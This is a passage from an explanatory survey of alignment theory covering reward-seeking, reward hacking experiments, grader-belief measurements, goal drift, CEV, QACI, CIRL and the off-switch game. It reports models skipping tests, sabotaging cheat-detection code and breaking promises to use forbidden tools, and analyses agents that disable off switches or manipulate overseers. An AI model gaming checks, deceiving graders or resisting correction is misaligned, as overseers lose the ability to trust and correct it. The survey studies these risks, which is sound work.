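A network might learn to pursue the reward itself, because it is perfectly correlated with reward in every training episode, more reliably than any shiny object or right-hand wall. Cohen and colleagues' argument about tampering doesn't settle whether this happens, because it concerns planners designed to maximise reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that reward usually shapes a policy without becoming its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. The network is processing litter, bins and the position of its arm at those moments, so the updates strengthen the computations that led the robot to put litter in the bin. Even if the robot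 later learns what the button does, training has not yet reinforced any computation aimed at pressing it. The robot's existing goals also give it a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting litter.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, because it selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for putting litter in bins, for example, training selects for litter in bins as strongly as for reward. Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Real training doesn't meet this condition, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

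He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and accepts that AIXI maximises reward by definition. This restriction matters because, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports, the writer Gwern Branwen objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A chess program such as AlphaZero, for example, searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what its training rewards.

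Researchers who expect capable networks to seek reward also argue from selection. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours a pattern of computation to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A pattern that favours whatever action the network expects to be rewarded causes such behaviour in every task. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. A network whose only goal was to make diamond after its release would first have to work out that scoring well in training helps it do so.

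Variety in training could strengthen this effect. Suppose each success multiplies the influence of every pattern that contributed to it by 1.01, and that 1,000 successes are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A pattern that helps with only one kind of task grows by about 10%. A reward-seeking pattern that contributed to every success grows about 21,000-fold, so it could begin a thousand times weaker and still dominate. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model, in which enough variety compensates for a low initial chance of reward-seeking.

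Turner's reply exposes a weakness in the calculation. The tendency to do what the instructions ask is also useful in every kind of task, and it grows just as fast. Variety in the tasks therefore favours general goals over narrow habits, but it favours reward-seeking over obedience only if the two lead to different behaviour in training. With a faulty test, a model can get more reward by satisfying the test than by following the instructions, and the update then weakens obedience and strengthens attention to the test.

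Language models also differ from Turner's robot because their pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning starts, they already have a concept of reward that it can reinforce. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how such a starting point would change his argument.

To test between the two views, researchers need situations in which reward and the task conflict. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is limited evidence that the model seeks reward. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model training on programming tasks had learned to make programs exit early or skip tests so that the tests would count as passed. A reward-seeker would do this, but so would a model with a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests, or one whose goal was to pass the tests.

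An Anthropic experiment later that year is more informative about how reward shapes a network. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where it could use them. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Similar rewards had led to different behaviour outside the programming tasks, so the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned to pursue. This fits Turner's account well but doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

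### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct test. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward program in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor after release. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on such beliefs without stating them, so reading its written reasoning is not enough to measure reward-seeking.

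The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbook passages. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers count the share $f$ that use comprehensions. The grader gap is

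$$\text{gap}=f(\text{grader likes comprehensions})-f(\text{grader likes for-loops}).$$

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 20% of programs, the gap is 60 percentage points. The gap is zero if what the model has read has no effect, and negative if the model follows the users' preference. The two parties have opposite preferences because, with only one stated preference, a model might write comprehensions just from having recently read a lot about them.

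Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. To check the method, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less deeply.

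Choosing a type of loop is a mild form of reward-seeking, because either type completes the task. Other tests came closer to a real conflict. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then needed the tool to finish its work. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. When researchers asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

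These results count against the idea that training leaves only a collection of task habits, at least in models like o3. They don't establish that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Hubinger and colleagues described an extreme form of the second possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues the base objective only as a means to its own objective. Following a grader's preferences also doesn't show that a model would tamper with the grader. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked, but either motive could explain this interest.

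A reward-seeker also undermines the tests that might expose it. If it can tell that a test rewards honesty, it will be honest there, and training on the test may only teach it more about what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking models repeatedly during training, not only after it ends.

### Goals given in a prompt

People give a language-model agent most of its goals after training, in a written prompt or as code that its output must satisfy. The agent's parameters contain what it learned in training about following instructions, and the specific goal is only in its input. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues examined appeared to keep pursuing its goal by repeatedly rereading that input.

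An agent that fails at a prompted goal may still be pursuing it but lack the ability to achieve it. To distinguish lack of ability from lack of pursuit, Tom Everitt and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested models' abilities individually in 2025. If a model measures blocks accurately when that is its only task, but carelessly when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it isn't using its full ability to pursue the goal. By this standard, most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Arghal and colleagues found a similar mixture of competence and distraction in their 2026 grid experiments with useless keys.

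An agent can also gradually stop following a prompted goal during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it in 2025 with a simulated stock market. They gave each agent a goal at the start, then pressured it to pursue a competing one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns in the accumulated text. When researchers repeated the test on newer models in 2026, the models largely resisted the same pressure. Many still drifted when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted, because its record of bad trades was now part of their input.

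## Goals defined by a calculation the agent must carry out

A formal goal can define the best outcome as whatever outcome a specified process would select, instead of describing that outcome directly. The agent must then estimate the result of the process. For example, designers who can't write down what makes a world good might define a world's utility as the score that certain people would give it after centuries of careful thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

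*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares such a definition to a statement in mathematics. Let $n$ be the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. This defines $n$ exactly, although nobody could ever count so many primes. Mathematicians can still estimate $n$, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ numbers below the limit is prime. A better mathematician could improve the estimate without changing $n$. Similarly, an agent can't run centuries of human thought, but it can estimate the result from what it knows about people and act on that estimate.

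### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) made an early proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his decision but not his "volition", since Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should estimate this and act on it where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He named three things that weaken an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if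 he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now.

Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a mild and muddled preference of 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

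CEV is an indirect goal but not a formal one, because Yudkowsky gave no formula for the extrapolation and thought ordinary programming could never produce one. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought the essay conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

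Christiano (2012) made the idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His goal uses a mathematical model of one human brain and a specified environment in which that brain reflects for centuries on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever function the brain finally settles on. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

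### QACI, step by step

Christiano's definition requires a model of a brain, which nobody has. In 2023, Leake and Persson proposed QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which does not require one. Its formula identifies a real person through a file on that person's computer.

Before anyone launches the AI, an engineer generates a large file of random bits, called the question file, and reads it immediately. If it looks random, she does nothing more. If it contains a readable question, she works on it for about a week and saves an answer. The real file will look random, so she never has to answer anything. But because she is ready to, there is a fact about what she would have answered if the file had contained a particular question.

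The formula starts with all the universes that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to those with simpler initial states. AIXI's mixture is similar, but its programs output only what the agent observes, while these compute entire universes, including the engineer and her file. Later moments in a universe have less weight. Leake, who explains the reasoning behind the formula in a dialogue, makes the weight inversely proportional to the square of the step number, so step 1,000 of the simulation has a millionth of the weight of step 1. He does this because if the weight halved at every step, step 1,000 would have less than $10^{-300}$ times the weight of step 1, and a world as old as ours would have almost no weight.

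The formula then has to locate the question file. It sums over pairs of programs, $f$ and $g$. Program $f$ splits the state of a universe, $\omega$, into the file $b$ and a remainder $\tau$ that contains everything else. Program $g$ combines this remainder with any other file $b'$ of the same length to produce an altered universe $\omega'$:

$$f(\omega)=(b,\tau),\qquad g(b',\tau)=\omega'.$$

In a universe of eight bits, 01101110, the file might be the 101 that starts at the third bit. To replace it with 000, $g$ returns 01000110. Program $f$ must then find 000 when it reads the altered universe. The weight of each pair is roughly

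$$w(f,g)\;\propto\;2^{-\ell(f,g)}\times\frac{\text{history shared by }\omega\text{ and }\omega'}{\text{running time of }f\text{ and }g},$$

where $\ell(f,g)$ is the length of the two programs in bits. The length penalty is the reason for using a large random file. A program that stored a copy of a one-gigabyte file, instead of finding it in the universe, would need about eight billion bits. A program that describes how to read a particular laptop's memory might need far fewer, and would have much more weight. The shared history matters because $g$ could otherwise produce a universe that contains the new file but a different engineer.

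Two marker files help identify our world. The engineers make one before the question file and the other after it, but before they launch the AI. The marker files might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and a full explanation of the plan. The formula counts a location for the question file only if the later marker file lies in that location's future.

At each location, the formula replaces the random bits with a message such as "return a good scoring of actions" and computes what happens next in the altered universe. The engineer reads the message, works on it and saves an answer, which another pair of programs finds. A short answer could appear by chance in many places, so she adds a signature, a long string that takes an expensive calculation to produce. The calculation must be feasible for the engineers but not for the AI, so they might, for example, use a quantum computer and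 give the AI only ordinary ones. For each pair of programs, the formula uses only the signed answers closest in time to the question, because an AI that somebody launches later might fill the world with forgeries.

The engineer writes her answer as mathematics. She can define a scoring function, which gives a number to every action available to the AI. She can also use her answer to submit a new question to the same procedure, which gives her another week to continue from her notes. She may include an expression that nobody could evaluate in practice, because the definition only requires the expression to have a value.

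Finally, the formula combines the scoring functions. In the simplest version, the score of an action $a$ is the weighted average

$$S(a)=\sum_{L}w(L)\sum_{s}P(s\mid L)\,s(a),$$

where $L$ ranges over the possible locations of the question file, $w(L)$ is the weight of each, and $P(s\mid L)$ is the share of its answers that define the scoring function $s$. These shares add up to 1 at every location, so a location doesn't lose weight because its answers are hard to find.

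The AI outputs the one action it estimates has the highest score, perhaps a command for a computer to run, and then stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI. The function $S$ serves as a utility function, but it scores actions instead of worlds. Leake and Persson could have had the engineer return a utility function over worlds, but they saw no benefit in doing so.

The same formula could define a goal for a diamond maker if the engineer wanted as much diamond as possible. Nobody would have to define carbon beforehand, because the engineer could spend as many weeks as she liked working out how to score actions by the diamond they produce.

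### Kosoy's proposal

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal also identifies a person within a model of the whole universe, but infers what the person wants from their behaviour. It builds on the theory of agents in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical universe runs. For example, suppose a robot would turn left if a program's output were 0 and right if it were 1. The robot's movement then shows that the universe runs the program.

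Kosoy's protocol is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. To classify the precursors, the AI would use a rough model of what humans are like and measure how directly each precursor affects it. It would reject any hypothesis in which a hostile agent is among its precursors, since such a hypothesis may describe a simulation designed to deceive it.

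The AI would then infer the person's utility function and maximise it. If someone takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, "pick red things" is a simpler explanation of their choices than a list of those exact items. Dewey's utility function, which fits any agent, would do badly on simplicity because it has to include the agent's entire policy. PreDCA uses only what the person did before the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by changing the person afterwards.

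Leake borrowed this reliance on the past for QACI, but worried that PreDCA might pick out a nearby fly or the process of evolution instead of the person. A file of known bits is easier to identify than an agent, whose definition is in dispute. But PreDCA doesn't require anyone to spend imaginary weeks writing mathematics. Kosoy's own concerns include possible gaps in the definition of a precursor and the lack of a plan for a good enough classifier. The AI would also stop deferring to its users once it was confident it had identified them, except as far as the inferred utility function required it.

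Kosoy reviewed the theory about a year later, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, and called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for alignment. She thinks the strongest objection to the theory is its monotonicity principle, which implies that running an extra computation can never make the world worse. People generally disagree, since they would rather some experiences, such as torture, never happened. Every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

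### The case for a fixed target

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that it would be better to build an AI that discovers which goals we would want on reflection than to program in a particular moral theory, which would raise many philosophical difficulties and immediate ethical ones. Leake argues for defining those goals mathematically, because the score of each action is then a fixed fact, like the number of primes below a limit, and a more capable AI can estimate it better. With a flawed hand-written goal, by contrast, a more capable AI does more damage.

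Supporters also think this approach offers an answer to ontology identification, the problem of finding a goal's terms in a model that the designers didn't write. Even if the AI replaces its model of physics, the formula stays the same, and the AI only has to estimate the formula's value again. Tampering should also be harder, because QACI's questions and answers lie in the past, before anyone launches the AI. If a running AI instead asked an engineer what she wanted, it could manipulate her answer.

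The AI could still influence the definition if the imagined engineer tried to predict what it would do. For example, if she decided to give high scores to whatever the AI would choose, the AI's choice would affect its own target, and it might favour a choice that makes the target easy to hit. She can avoid this by not reasoning about the AI until she knows how to do so safely, so this part of the protection depends on her judgement rather than the formula.

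A fixed target also doesn't guarantee good behaviour until the AI can estimate it well. A less capable AI might do irreversible damage by acting on a poor estimate. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to favour actions the AI has overrated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Yudkowsky's AI would stop in such a case, whereas the QACI formula doesn't specify how accurate an estimate must be before the AI acts on it.

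### Locations in the wrong world

Some of the formula's weight will fall on the wrong locations, and Leake distinguishes harmless errors of this kind from hostile ones. As an example of a harmless error, suppose 60% of the weight falls on the real engineer and 40% on unrelated places where the right bits occur by accident. If scores run from 0 to 1, a large number of unrelated scoring functions will average about 0.5 for every action. They therefore add about 0.2 to every action's total, which doesn't change the engineer's ranking of the actions.

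Now suppose one attacker controls that 40%. The engineer's function gives 0.9 to the best action and 0.5 to a mediocre one. The attacker's function gives 0 to the best action and 1 to the mediocre one, which happens to suit the attacker. The totals are

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0=0.54\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=0.70,$$

so the AI chooses the mediocre action. In this example, the attacker needs only about 29% of the weight to change the outcome.

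Leake expects such attackers to be mainly hostile superintelligences, either alien or built on Earth. An alien one might use the many branches of a quantum universe to generate every possible file, including ours. The signatures, the marker files and the preference for early answers are defences against this, but Leake isn't sure they are enough and would like someone who understands physics better to examine the problem. Leake and Persson also suggest replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which limits how much scoring functions can gain from threats against one another, but they haven't settled on it.

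A related worry is that a distant attacker could take over such an AI through blackmail. A commenter in *An argument against indirect normativity* accepts this danger but says it also applies to AIs with other goals, if they can reason about agents that make credible commitments. This is a fair reply about blackmail in general, but QACI has an additional weakness, because an attacker who captures its locations can change the goal itself.

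### One engineer's reflection

QACI may depend on a single person, whereas CEV draws on all of humanity. Leake answers that a reasonable engineer would describe a process through which everyone could reflect on their values and settle their conflicts, rather than impose her own tastes by, for example, making everyone watch her favourite television programme. Leake accepts that this would lock in the engineer's views about how people ought to reflect. The designers therefore need to choose someone whose views on this are sound.

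They also depend on her continuing to work in strange circumstances. The probability that a random file spells out a given 30-character message is about $2^{-240}$, so an engineer who finds a question in the file can be practically certain that she exists only in the AI's calculation. Leake believes some people understand the situation well enough to carry on, and claims to be one of them. Nobody can test this in advance, because people in a rehearsal would know they were real.

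Accidents are easier to deal with. If each week of work had a 1% chance of failing, perhaps because a truck hit the engineer, a chain of 500 weeks would succeed only about 0.7% of the time. She can instead send each question to three copies of herself and continue if at least one returns a usable answer. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million, and the chain succeeds 99.95% of the time. But copies of one person share blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake in moral reasoning.

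It's also unclear whether reflection leads to a single answer. Yudkowsky thought that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. QACI still produces a definite score, because it averages over the possible answers, but that score may not be a good one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* quotes a saying that mathematics is a game with rules but no goal, and philosophy is a game with a goal but no rules. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but the engineer has no comparable way to tell whether her reflection has gone wrong.

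### Estimating the score and building the agent

Nobody can compute QACI's formula, which includes the entire history of every universe that a computer could simulate. Leake replies that people already make reasonable guesses about quantities defined in this way. For example, asking what somebody in the next room is thinking about is, taken literally, asking about the whole history of the universe up to that point, but a friend can often guess the answer. The AI could also ask people for help.

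This shows that a definition can be useful even if it is impossible to compute, but not that QACI's score is easy to estimate. The friend is guessing about one ordinary moment, whereas the AI has to compare the scores its actions would get after someone had reasoned for perhaps hundreds of weeks in circumstances nobody has ever experienced. It needs to know which actions her final function would score highest, though it doesn't need to predict her exact words.

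A commenter on Leake's dialogue objects that such an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all, and would prefer a system whose abilities people could increase gradually. Supporters answer that because QACI scores actions, a weaker AI could choose a modest one, such as printing advice for people. That would limit the harm from a poor estimate if the AI could tell how poor its estimate was.

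The formal-goal alignment programme, to which QACI belongs, has two problems to solve: finding a formal goal that leads to good outcomes when an AI pursues it, and building an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that without a technical solution to the second problem, the designer's intentions would make no difference to the outcome. Training an AI to pursue QACI carries the usual risk of goal misgeneralisation, and engineers also can't reward the AI for estimating a score correctly if they can't compute the score. They could train it on smaller problems with known answers, but would have to hope that both its accuracy and its goal carried over to the full problem.

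Leake assumes an AI that does its best to answer a mathematical problem and has no other goal. It would have a reason to seize more computers to improve its answer, so the designers would have to prevent it from affecting the world except through its chosen action. Leake doesn't explain how to build such an AI, because publishing a method could help others build a dangerous one. Leake also argues that the lack of a published method is little evidence that the problem is hard, since humanity wouldn't long survive publication. Even if that is right, it isn't evidence that anyone can solve the problem.

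Leake founded a non-profit, Orthogonal, to pursue this programme, and in *Orthogonal* called QACI its foremost agenda "for the moment". Leake and Persson believe their formula has most of the critical details filled in. Leake calls it a solid foundation that still needs a lot of work, and lists problems for others to work on. One is that somebody in the altered universe might launch a hostile AI during the week the engineer spends writing her answer.

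## Learning the objective from people

QACI takes its goal from an answer that one engineer would have written before the AI's launch. An agent can also learn its goal while it runs, from what people choose, rate or say. A reward or utility function inferred in this way is a learned objective.

### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't know which utility function is the right one. Its designers supply a set of candidates and a rule, $P(U\mid h)$, for how probable each candidate $U$ is after a history $h$. The agent then chooses

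$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_{t-1},a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

This is the ordinary expected-utility rule, except that each history's score is the average of the candidates' scores for it, weighted by how strongly that history supports each candidate.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a delivery to the right place scores 1, and finding out where the customer is lowers the score by 0.1. Dewey's formula judges plans by the probabilities that the drone will have at the end of each history, so finding out first has an expected score of 0.9, and the drone does it. If the drone used its present probabilities instead, delivering to either place would have an expected score of 0.5 whatever it learned, and finding out would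 only reduce that score.

The inner sum depends only on $h$, so it is a utility function on histories. A value learner is therefore an ordinary maximiser with a fixed formal goal. The designers have written a rule for interpreting evidence into that goal instead of a definition of diamond.

A bad rule for learning an objective from a person can give the agent a reason to manipulate that person. Suppose an engineer will announce at noon whether she wants diamond or graphite, and the agent considers both equally likely. In the afternoon it can make either 10 grams of diamond or 1,000 grams of graphite, and it scores one point for each gram of the material she wants. If she decides freely, the agent expects 505 points. If the rule takes whatever she announces as the objective, the agent can score 1,000 by talking her into graphite. If the rule instead treats her announcement as evidence of a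 preference she already had, an announcement the agent caused provides no evidence of that preference. Both materials remain equally likely, so making graphite has an expected score of 500, and the agent does better by letting her decide freely.

The good rule meets a general condition. For every action $a$ and every candidate $U$,

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,P(U\mid o,a)=P(U),$$

so the agent can expect to learn which candidate is right but can't expect to push the answer in a chosen direction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, says that the problem of manipulation can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions.

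Practical approximations may lose this protection. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether an agent would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Its example is a program that picks out the nines among handwritten digits, using a scoring network that people keep retraining with their corrections. If the program rates its actions by the network it expects to have later, it gains from pressing the button, because the altered people could train that network to give every action a high score. The program could instead plan with a deliberately false model in which its actions never affect the corrections.

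### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dewey left designers to decide what counts as evidence about a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour as the evidence and searches for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. A robot that adopted this function as its own would be an odd assistant, because after observing people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of for them.

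*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning the objective as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows a parameter $\theta$ that determines how good each outcome is, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over $\theta$. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world, the person's action and the robot's action. The robot therefore always works to maximize the person's reward, and learning about $\theta$ helps it do so.

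In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot at first considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. After seeing two staples, the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is 1/6. It expects 90 staples to be worth 75 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes staples.

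A person who ignored the robot would always make two of whichever item she liked better. At $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. But if two staples lead the robot to make 90 more, these are worth only 45.9, whereas a mixed pair leads it to make 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The mixed pair is worth making as long as

$$1+50\ \ge\ (2+90)(1-\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+50\ \ge\ (2+90)\,\theta,$$

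that is, for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92. In the best joint solution, then, people teach, and a robot that reads their actions as ordinary efficient behaviour will misunderstand them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. An expert demonstration went directly to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward from its mistakes about the reward function after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve such games and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated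 people also taught the robot.

A robot may learn little about a person's goal from an action, even if the person chooses perfectly. Suppose an operator who wants only diamond always uses the hot setting, while one who is happy with diamond or graphite uses hot and cold equally often. If the robot starts out considering the two goals equally likely, one hot choice raises the probability of the diamond goal only to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling, which appears whenever the best actions for one goal are among the best actions for another.

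### The off-switch game

A robot that learns from people's choices can also learn from their decision to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act immediately without consulting a person, switch itself off, or announce the action and let her decide. Switching off is worth 0 to her and the action is worth $U$, which she knows but the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game in which Nature first draws $U$ from a known distribution.

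Suppose the diamond controller assigns a new heating schedule an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$. If the engineer always decides correctly, she will stop only the bad schedule, so asking her first has an expected value of $0.8\times10=8$. The controller leaves the switch working because her decision carries information about $U$, not because a separate rule tells it to.

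Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Asking is worth $8-12e$, which exceeds 4 only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the controller were 99% sure that the schedule was good, acting at once would be worth 9.7, and asking would be better only if her error rate were below 2%. In general, if $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action proceed, the gain from asking is

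$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}.$$

If her decision were unrelated to $U$, $\Delta$ could never be positive. A controller that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by consulting someone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this isn't always bad, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't secure deference by making the robot as unsure as possible.

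They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the controller could run a test batch that revealed $U$ but reduced the payoff by 1, disabling the switch and testing would be worth 7, while asking an engineer who errs 10% of the time would be worth 6.8. The uncertainty that made the controller defer would then make it investigate on its own, and after the test it would have even less reason to ask the engineer.

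*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove the robot's incentive to follow instructions altogether. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the robot computes $2+52\theta$. It is still unsure about $\theta$ and still learns from the person, but it now values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than it expects from the safe action or from shutting down, so no instruction can change its choice. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases and gains at most 2 in the rest, so the expected result is negative whatever she does.

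Carey compares this with a robot that has a hard-coded rule to stop on command. The person first orders the safe action, then a shutdown. A sound robot earns 1, and a faulty one starts the risky action and then stops, so the expected result is 0.9. The rule fails if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome in a way that keeps the button from working. Still, one small module is easier to check than every assumption about people's values, and people most need an off switch when those assumptions are wrong.

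### Direct learning and counterfactual rewards

Everitt and colleagues analyse two kinds of agent that learn a reward function but gain nothing by steering the learning toward a particular result. Their *direct-learning* agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and whatever the user provides as evidence about it, as in cooperative IRL. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows her correction is trustworthy.

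If the user's data affects neither the world nor the reward directly, and gives no information about how the world will develop, the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but the agent might also get more information by interrogating the user against her will.

The designers have to supply the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of data under each possible reward function. An agent can learn how a furnace behaves by checking its predictions against a thermometer, but no instrument measures the intended reward, so the agent can't check which values lie behind which behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't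 describe data that the agent has tampered with.

A *counterfactual-reward* agent does not need a likelihood. It predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that function. Bribing the engineer does not change that function, because the harmless policy would not have bribed her. The designers have to choose the policy, and the agent has to learn enough about cause and effect to predict how people would have responded to it.

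This agent can disregard a correction that people have good reason to make. Suppose the harmless policy is for the controller to stand idle beside the engineer. The real controller runs the press at high pressure and the chamber cracks, so the engineer forbids high pressure. If the controller had stood idle, the chamber would not have cracked and the engineer would not have forbidden high pressure. The controller may therefore keep running the press at high pressure.

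Everitt and colleagues suggest making either agent ignore future changes to its learning process when it plans. Users could then replace a faulty process with one that keeps the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

### Separating values from mistakes

Any rule that connects behaviour with values is itself a formal specification, and it can be wrong. Suppose a press operator wants as much diamond as possible but misreads a gauge and ends every run five minutes early. A program that infers his goal assumes that an operator who wants diamond would accidentally stop early in 10% of runs, and that one who prefers short runs would stop early in 90%. Each early stop therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers short runs by nine. After ten runs, those odds have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and observing more runs only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

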